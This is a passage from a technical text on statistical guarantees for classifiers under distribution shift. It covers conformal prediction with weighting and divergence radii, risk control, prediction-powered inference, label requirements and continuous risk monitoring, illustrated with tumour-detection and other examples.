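Liu and colleagues' procedure issues no certificate when no confidence threshold meets its requirements. When a system may return several labels, an error means that the true label is missing from the set. Such a system always has a safe setting, because a set containing every label must include the true one. The developer can therefore choose a permitted error rate and enlarge the sets until they meet it. Coverage here means the probability that the set contains the true label, whereas in the previous section it meant the share of inputs answered.

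### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any trained classifier into one that returns sets of labels. It requires a permitted miss rate α and n labelled calibration examples not used in training.

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives that label.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label.
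3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration patches have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. Then k is 8 and the threshold is 0.60, so the system returns every label with a probability of at least 40%. A patch with a 97% probability of tumour gets the set {tumour}, and one with 55% gets both labels.

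If the new patch comes from the same distribution as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the sorted list. With probability 8/10 it is among the eight smallest, in which case the patch's prediction set contains the true label. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and without ties it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold for any classifier, but an inaccurate one will need larger sets.

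The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. A distribution shift breaks this condition. In the example of patches with crowded nuclei (a) or sparse nuclei (b), a calibrated classifier gives scores of 0.25 for tumour and 0.75 for healthy on a, and 0.875 for tumour and 0.125 for healthy on b. With α = 0.2 and unlimited source data, the threshold is 0.25, so each set contains only the classifier's answer. Under covariate shift, coverage falls from 80% on the source to 77% on the target.

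The loss of coverage can be larger on real data. Cauchois and colleagues measured 88% coverage against a 95% target on the new CIFAR-10 test set described earlier, and 80% against a 90% target on the new ImageNet test set.

### Weighting the calibration examples

Under covariate shift, density ratios can correct the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give calibration example i the weight

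w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

where x is the new input. The new input gets the remaining weight, which counts as an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of all calibration examples up to that score add up to at least 1 − α. Coverage on the target is then at least 1 − α if covariate shift and overlap hold and the density ratio is known up to a constant factor.

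In the example with a and b, scores up to 0.25 now have only 77% of the weight, so the threshold rises to 0.75. The system returns both labels on a and "healthy" on b. Coverage under covariate shift rises from 77% to 98%, and the average set grows from 1 label to 1.84. Coverage exceeds 80% by this much because only four scores are possible.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. The target coverage was 90%:

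| Method | Average coverage under shift |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 82.2% |
| True density ratios | 90.8% |
| Estimated density ratios | 91.0% |

Here the sets were intervals of predicted noise levels. Weighting reduced the effective sample size, so coverage varied more between splits. Weighted intervals were also longer than unweighted ones based on the same effective sample size. The data had only five features, which makes density ratios much easier to estimate than for images. Even so, one of the two estimation methods sometimes produced infinite weights, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the estimated probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

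If a new input has more than a share α of the total weight, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. In the earlier example of 100 small shifts, half the target patients have a density ratio above 90. With α = 0.1 and 800 calibration examples whose ratios average 1, about half the patients would get a set containing every label, and the coverage guarantee would still hold.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to label shift, with weights equal to the ratio of class frequencies.

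### A threshold for every shift within a radius

A developer who cannot estimate density ratios can raise the threshold enough to cover every distribution within a declared divergence of the source. A miss is a 0-1 loss, so the earlier bounds for divergence balls apply, and Cauchois and colleagues use them in reverse. For the χ²-divergence, they find the source coverage β that satisfies

β − √( χ² · β(1 − β) ) = 1 − α

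and take the β-quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold, with a small correction for finite samples. Their printed formula has 2ρ in place of χ², which is right if ρ is half the χ²-divergence. With the definition printed beside it, the threshold is higher than necessary but still valid.

For a target coverage of 90%, the required source coverage is:

| χ²-divergence | Source coverage β |
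|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 96.1% |
| 1 | 99.2% |
| 2.6 | 99.6% |

The last row uses the smallest divergence compatible with the tumour network's errors at the harder hospital. The threshold in that row is infinite with fewer than about 280 independent calibration examples. If the slide is the unit of sampling, the training hospitals supply at most 30 such examples.

To choose a radius, Cauchois and colleagues look for parts of the source data where coverage is low. They pick random directions in the input space and examine slices perpendicular to each one. They then raise the threshold until coverage is at least 1 − α in every sufficiently large slice, for most directions, and use the radius that corresponds to this threshold. A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which scores rise most. Both versions assume that future shifts will resemble variation within the source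 data, which the data cannot confirm.

On the new image test sets, the resulting prediction sets contained the true label more often than the standard ones and were not substantially larger. Cauchois and colleagues also shifted nine regression datasets along their main direction of variation. With a fixed divergence radius of 0.01, average coverage stayed above the 95% target on five datasets where the standard method had fallen below it. On one of these five, the actual divergence was 3.65, far outside the radius, so the coverage there was not due to the guarantee.

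### Small movements and a few arbitrary changes

Divergence balls exclude a faint tint that leaves the source and target with no images in common. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow two kinds of change at once. Every example may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of examples may then change into anything. If the score changes by at most k per unit of movement, the threshold is

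(1 − α + ρ)-quantile of the calibration scores + kε

The threshold includes the extra kε to allow for the movement and uses a higher quantile to allow for the arbitrary changes. For α = 10%, ρ = 3% and a tint that changes no score by more than 0.05, the threshold is the 93% quantile plus 0.05. If ρ is at least α, the threshold provides no useful limit, because the arbitrary changes alone could cause at least as many misses as α permits.

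The developer has to declare ε and ρ and compute k. The square root of x between 0 and 1 has no finite k, although Aolaritei and colleagues state that any continuous score on a closed and bounded set does. When the moved images keep their labels, the developer can use a neural network verifier instead of k. For each calibration image, the verifier computes an upper bound on the true label's score over all images within ε of it, and the threshold is the (1 − α + ρ)-quantile of these bounds.

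In tests on handwritten digits and ImageNet, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to every pixel and changed up to 5% of the labels. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while their method stayed above the 90% target. But they set k to 2 by hand instead of using an estimated Lipschitz constant, which made the sets too large, so the results are measurements of coverage and not certified guarantees.

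They also used iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, where the target photographs come from cameras in new places. At settings that gave exactly 90% coverage, the prediction sets had about 7 labels per photograph. But they found these settings by measuring coverage with target labels, and left the estimation of ε and ρ to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same threshold to safe planning in changed environments.

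### Controlling other losses

Conformal risk control extends the idea to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The developer picks the least cautious setting for which

(n · measured risk + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

When the loss counts misses, this method is the same as split conformal prediction. In the example with nine patches, one calibration patch lies above the threshold, which gives (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) drops the condition that the loss never rises, and handles shift by weighting. According to the paper, estimated weights still lack a complete finite-sample guarantee.

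These guarantees hold on average over calibration samples. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the true coverage after one calibration typically differs from 90% by about 1 percentage point, and nearly half of calibrations give coverage below 90%. A hospital that calibrates once may want a guarantee that, like a certificate, fails with probability at most δ. High-probability risk control provides one. The version by Almeida and colleagues for covariate shift tests the settings one at a time, from the most cautious to the least, and stops at the first failure. All the settings that passed are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unsafe one can be among them only if the first unsafe setting passed its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

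The test resembles a series of bets that the risk is below α. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it, for each source example, by

1 − ν · (w·L − α) / B

where w is the density ratio, L the loss, B the cap on w, and ν a stake between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier examples. If the target risk is above α, each factor is below 1 on average, and the capital reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. A setting passes if the capital gets that far. With α = δ = 0.05, ν = 1 and no errors, this takes 62 examples without a shift and 302 with B = 5.

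The test can also bound an error rate within one class, such as the false alarm rate on healthy patches. The developer uses the usual loss on healthy patches and a fixed loss of α on tumour patches, then weights both by w. The weighted average exceeds α exactly when the false alarm rate exceeds α. A hospital can bound the rate of missed tumours in the same way.

Almeida and colleagues tried to keep the false positive rate of a simulated fraud detector below 5% with 95% confidence. Without weights, the rate reached twice that limit for customers with high credit risk. Weighting kept the rate within the limit except for medium-risk customers, where it was about 0.25 percentage points too high, probably because of errors in the estimated weights.

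On DomainNet, which has 345 classes of objects in six styles, the miss rate stayed below the intended 10% limit for only two styles, photographs and quick drawings. Almeida and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption does not hold there. Weighting still brought the miss rate closer to 10% for the other four styles. The prediction sets were also large, averaging roughly ten or more labels in every style and roughly 50 or more for infographics.

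*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes the guarantee hold at all sample sizes at once, so a developer can keep adding data and stop at any time. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) covers systems whose decisions affect the data they later receive, if the developer can calculate the weights.

### What average coverage can hide

Coverage is an average over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can have 90% coverage and still miss the true label for every person in the remaining 10%. The paper's remedy uses a small labelled target sample to predict where the model fails.

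Tibshirani and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous inputs, any method whose guarantee holds at every possible input and for all distributions must return intervals of infinite expected length.

Average coverage also does not limit the error rate among single-label sets, just as Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee does not limit the error rate among answers. Suppose a tumour classifier returns both labels for 80% of patches and one label for the rest. Coverage is 90% even if half of the single labels are wrong.

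### Coverage for each class requires target labels

A hospital may want 90% coverage separately for tumour patches and healthy ones. The usual method is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class. This works under label shift, because the scores within each class keep the same distribution. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* reports how it performed under other shifts, with a target coverage of 90%. Each cell gives the result with one shared threshold, then with separate thresholds:

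| Shift | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 83.8%, 82.4% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.56, 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 98.1%, 97.4% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 97.2%, 94.5% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |
| Human actions, new dataset and sensor | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |

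In the second row, average coverage is 98.1%, but for one class the prediction set omits the true label four times out of five. Separate thresholds nearly solve the problem there but have almost no effect in the last row. The source thresholds can't be used to predict which of these will happen.

The paper proves that this is unavoidable without target labels if inputs and labels may shift together in any way. A set containing every label always covers the true one, so the theorem concerns the size of the sets.

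Suppose half the target images have a new stain. The other half look familiar, contain equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, and are easy to classify. The images with the new stain are either all healthy or all tumour, and unlabelled data cannot show which.

If the images with the new stain are all tumour, tumours make up 75% of the target, and the system may omit the label "tumour" on at most 7.5% of the target. It must therefore include "tumour" on at least 85% of the images with the new stain. If those images are all healthy, the same calculation applies to "healthy". A system without target labels has to meet both requirements, so it must return at least 1.35 labels per target image on average. A system that knew the labelling rule would need to return only 0.9, because it could return an empty set for 10% of each class.

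Average coverage has the same problem in this example, with a minimum of 1.3 labels. The theorem still allows label-free guarantees under an assumption such as covariate shift, label shift or a cap on the joint density ratio. Without such an assumption, the developer needs labelled target examples from every class.

### Language models

Free text has no short list of possible labels, so a method called conformal factuality filters the answer instead. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes how it splits an answer into separate claims, scores each for its risk of being wrong, and deletes those above a calibrated threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested the method with small language models as scorers, on biographies, mathematics and general questions. The guarantee often failed on all three datasets when the calibration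 data came from a different distribution from the test data.

Two methods correct for shift using information about the new questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, coverage was more reliable than with the standard method, especially under large shifts. The weights are based on similarity rather than a density ratio, so Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem does not automatically apply. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) assumes that the target is a new mixture of known domains and trains a classifier to recognise them. In one test, the share of hallucinations detected varied less between mixtures than with standard conformal prediction. The coverage guarantee for its prediction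 sets requires the domain classifier's probabilities to be accurate on average across many groups of inputs.

A language model's scores can also shift when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studied eight small models on four datasets. Changing the numerical precision of a model's weights or the randomness of its output after calibration invalidated the guarantee. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a model was shown other models unanimously giving a wrong answer. Reweighting calibration examples based on their questions cannot correct either problem, because the distribution of questions has not changed.

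Shift can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the costs of AI agents, calibrated a limit on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage was 98.8% instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. Adjusting the limit as outcomes arrived brought coverage back to 90.0%, but this requires feedback from the target distribution.

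## Certificates from labelled target examples and monitoring

Labelled examples from the target distribution can replace almost every assumption the other certificates need. Suppose the new hospital labels 1,000 randomly chosen patches. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01, the target error is at most 4.8 percentage points above the measured error, however the distribution has shifted. If the tumour network got 32.7% of these patches wrong, the bound would be 37.5%.

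The bound is much tighter when the network makes no mistakes on the labelled examples. A predictor with error rate r gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives an upper bound on r of 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 0.46% for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

A label-free certificate can be judged by how many target labels would give an equally tight bound. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the DIS² bound with logits differed from the true error by 0.149 on average. A Hoeffding bound needs about 104 target labels to achieve the same average distance. The Hellinger certificate gives a bound of 12.9% for a source error of 5% at ρ = 0.1. If the target error is still 5%, about 370 target labels give the same bound on average, without anyone having to declare a radius. A label-free certificate is therefore most useful when a few hundred target labels are unavailable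 or too expensive.

The labelled examples must be drawn independently, and the developer must not have used them to train or choose the network. As with the source data, patches from one slide are not independent, so 1,000 patches from ten slides could give a margin of 0.48.

### Correcting model-made labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with a large number of model-made labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average outcome in two steps. They average the model's predictions f over N unlabelled examples, then subtract the average prediction error, f − Y, on n labelled examples:

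estimate = average of f (unlabelled) − average of f − Y (labelled)

The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, provided that both samples come from the same distribution and the model was trained on other data. An approximate 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N )

With labels alone, the expression under the root is Var(Y)/n. The predictions help when their errors vary less than the outcomes do.

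In the earlier example, a language model approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Half of the new answers are correct, so the model approves 55% of them overall. On a labelled sample of the new questions, the approval rate exceeds the accuracy by 5 points on average, so the corrected estimate is 50%. With 1,000 labelled answers and 100,000 unlabelled ones, the interval is ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.1 for the labels alone. The model's verdicts narrow the interval as much as about 670 extra labels would.

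A poor judge widens the interval. If it approved 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the interval would be ±3.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) adapts to the quality of the predictions, in effect giving poor ones less weight. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers the case where no good model exists yet, and trains one on the labelled sample. This method was consistently more powerful than setting aside part of the labels for training.

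These intervals rely on a normal approximation, so they are not quite certificates. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give finite-sample versions, but their width depends on the choice of inequality. The prediction error ranges from −1 to 1, which doubles the Hoeffding margin for the labelled part. In the example, the total margin at δ = 0.01 would be about 0.10, twice the margin from the labels alone. To get a smaller margin than the labels alone give, the developer needs an inequality that uses the small variance.

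### Learning where the old model fails

A small labelled sample can also show which inputs the model gets wrong. In audited conformal prediction, Zhou and colleagues split the labelled target sample in half and use it as follows:

1. On one half, record whether the old model's answer is right, and train an audit model to predict this from the input and the old model's confidence.
2. With two classes, give the old model's answer the probability that the audit model predicts, and give the other class the rest.
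3. Use the other half to calibrate prediction sets from these new probabilities.

The average coverage guarantee holds even if the audit model is useless, because the calibration examples come from the target distribution and were not used to train the model.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17 with a network trained at one hospital. The target contained 90% images from that hospital and 10% from another. They estimated how hard each image was from the network's accuracy on similar images, using 5,000 further labelled examples. On the hardest group, the network was right about 17% of the time. All methods had about 90% coverage overall:

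| Method | Hardest images covered, 200 labels | Labels per set | Hardest images covered, 1,000 labels | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 18% | 1.03 | 22% | 1.04 |
| With audit model | 64% | 1.07 | 87% | 1.03 |
| With retrained network | 86% | 1.39 | 89% | 1.20 |

With 1,000 labels, the audit model covers nearly as many of the hardest images as retraining does and produces smaller prediction sets, but with 200 labels it leaves more than a third of those images uncovered.

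A second version calibrates separately for inputs that the audit model rates as reliable or unreliable. Coverage among the truly unreliable inputs is then at least

1 − α − (1 + α) · (share of inputs put in the wrong group) / (share of inputs that are truly unreliable)

If 10% of inputs are unreliable, the audit model misplaces 2% and α is 0.1, the formula guarantees only 68%. The developer also cannot observe the share of misplaced inputs, so the formula describes when the method works but does not certify it.

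### How many labels each class needs

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proposes an audit that sets a separate threshold for each class from target labels. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest score among a class's m labelled examples. For 90% coverage, this is too low with probability 0.9^m. The audit allows each of K classes a failure probability of δ/(2K), so it needs

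m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/0.9)

With 60 classes and δ = 0.05, m is 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer than m labels, its threshold is infinite and it appears in every prediction set. For tumour and healthy patches with δ = 0.01, m is 57.

These minimum numbers give valid but large sets. In a test on recognising 60 human actions, sets based on 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. To bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value, the total number of labels must grow as K · ln K / ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels. The paper proves that no method that fixes each class's label count in advance can do better in general.

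Random sampling requires even more labels when some classes are rare. In a simulation with 345 classes, the audit needed 91 labels per class, or 345 × 91 = 31,395 in total. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, a random sample of that size still left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

### The value of target labels for learning

Target labels can also improve the predictor. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) study how low the excess risk can get with n_P labelled source examples and n_Q labelled target examples. They assume that the best classifier in the class on the source is also the best on the target.

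Their transfer exponent τ describes how well success on the source carries over. A classifier with excess risk e on the source has excess risk of at most the order of e^(1/τ) on the target. For a class of VC dimension v and labels without noise, their method has an excess risk of the order of the smaller of

(v/n_P)^(1/τ) and v/n_Q

apart from constants and logarithms. Noise changes the exponents, and Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

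For example, suppose v = 10 and n_P = 1,000,000. If τ = 2, the source sample is worth about 3,200 target labels, so adding 1,000 target labels barely helps. If τ = 4, it is worth about 180, and adding 1,000 target labels reduces the excess risk from about 5.6% to 1%. Source examples concentrated near the boundary between the classes can even be worth more than target examples.

The formula implies that a developer who knew which sample was less informative could discard it with little increase in error. But τ is unknown, and comparing the two resulting classifiers on held-out target data adds an error of order 1/√n_Q. Hanneke and Kpotufe's algorithm avoids this comparison. It keeps every classifier whose error on the target sample is statistically close to the lowest, then picks the one with the lowest source error. The best classifier is very probably among those kept, so the chosen classifier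 has both the source and the target guarantees.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also give a procedure for buying labels. It spends similar amounts on source and target labels, doubling the spending each round. It stops when the target labels are sufficient by themselves, or when all classifiers that fit the source labels well agree on nearly all unlabelled target inputs. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the total cost is no more than that of using only source labels or only target labels, whichever is cheaper. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical, and the constants in the rates depend on unknown properties of the distributions.

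### Tracking risk over time

A certificate based on this month's labels may no longer hold next month, because the target distribution can shift again. Repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that tests fresh data every month, with a 1% false-alarm rate each time, has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in five years.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They compute an upper confidence bound on the source risk once. As target labels arrive, they update a lower confidence bound on the target risk that holds at all times simultaneously, with high probability. The alarm sounds when

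lower bound on target risk > upper bound on source risk + tolerance

If the two bounds fail with probabilities that add up to δ, a harmless shift triggers an alarm with probability at most δ, however long the test runs. The method requires a bounded loss and independent examples.

A simple way to get such a lower bound is to divide the failure probability among the checks, giving check i a share proportional to 1/i². Suppose the upper bound on the tumour network's source error is 5%, the tolerance is 5 points and the target bound may fail with probability 0.005. If the network misclassifies 32.7% of patches from the start and the hospital checks after every 50 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives lower bounds of 8.6% at the first check and 13.7% at the second. The alarm sounds at the second check, after 100 labels, because the lower bound then exceeds 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that bounds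 designed for continuous monitoring are tighter than corrections of this kind.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion, using a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to the human eye. In a test of prediction sets on CIFAR-10, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerance of 5 points.

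If the target drifts, the test tracks the running risk, which is the average since monitoring began and can stay low after a recent failure. Suppose the tumour network has processed 10,000 labelled patches with an error of 3.4% when its error jumps to 32.7%. The running risk does not reach 10% until about 2,900 patches later. Starting a new test at every example solves this problem, but then the guarantee is only that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ examples on average. For δ = 0.01 that is only 100 examples, so δ would have to be far smaller.

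The absence of an alarm is not a certificate, because the test may have too few labels to raise one. To certify the running risk continuously, the developer needs an upper bound on it that holds at all times. The same techniques can provide this bound.

### Monitoring with few or no labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the running risk, aiming to detect harmful shifts sooner while controlling false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with the output of a model trained to predict them, and raises an alarm when high predicted errors become significantly more common. The second method requires predicted errors to stay informative about true errors after the shift. If the label codes were reversed, for example, the true errors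 would change but the predicted errors would not.

An estimator's accuracy can also depend on the cause of the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. In the earlier example of a music service, reweighting was accurate when more users really became inactive, but not when a fault recorded zero activity. Another estimator matches new records to similar source records and keeps the source labels. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change.

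The paper's remedy uses records that the data pipeline keeps, such as whether a table lookup failed or how old a stored value was. The developer reproduces the fault on labelled source data, then reweights the data to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect. In a test combining a real population change with simulated missing data, the method's average error for the music service was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.112 for assuming no change.

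This is still only an estimate, and it assumes that users with the same values of the unaffected features have the same distribution of other features and outcomes as before. In a 12-week simulation where true labels took 37 days to arrive, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the rate of cancellations nearly doubled.

### Rare failures and imperfect labels

Certifying an error rate below one in 1,000 at δ = 0.01 takes 4,603 labelled examples, all predicted correctly. For one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million. Rare classes cause the same difficulty. If 1% of patches contain tumour, a random sample of 1,000 has about ten tumours. Even if the network catches all ten, it could be missing up to 37% of tumours. Labelling more of the patches that the network flags would not help, because the missed tumours are in the patches it does not flag.

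Wrong labels limit how low an error any sample can certify. If the pathologist mislabels at most 2% of patches, the true error can exceed the measured disagreement rate by up to 2 points. A network whose predictions match all 1,000 labels then has a certified error of 2.46% instead of 0.46%. The 2% limit on mislabelling has to be declared or measured.

Even when every label is right, the sample may not represent future use. If 5% of next year's patches come from a scanner that the hospital has not yet bought, today's labels provide no evidence about the error rate on those patches. Counting them all as errors raises the bound from 0.46% to about 5.4%. The 5% is again a declared limit on the shift.
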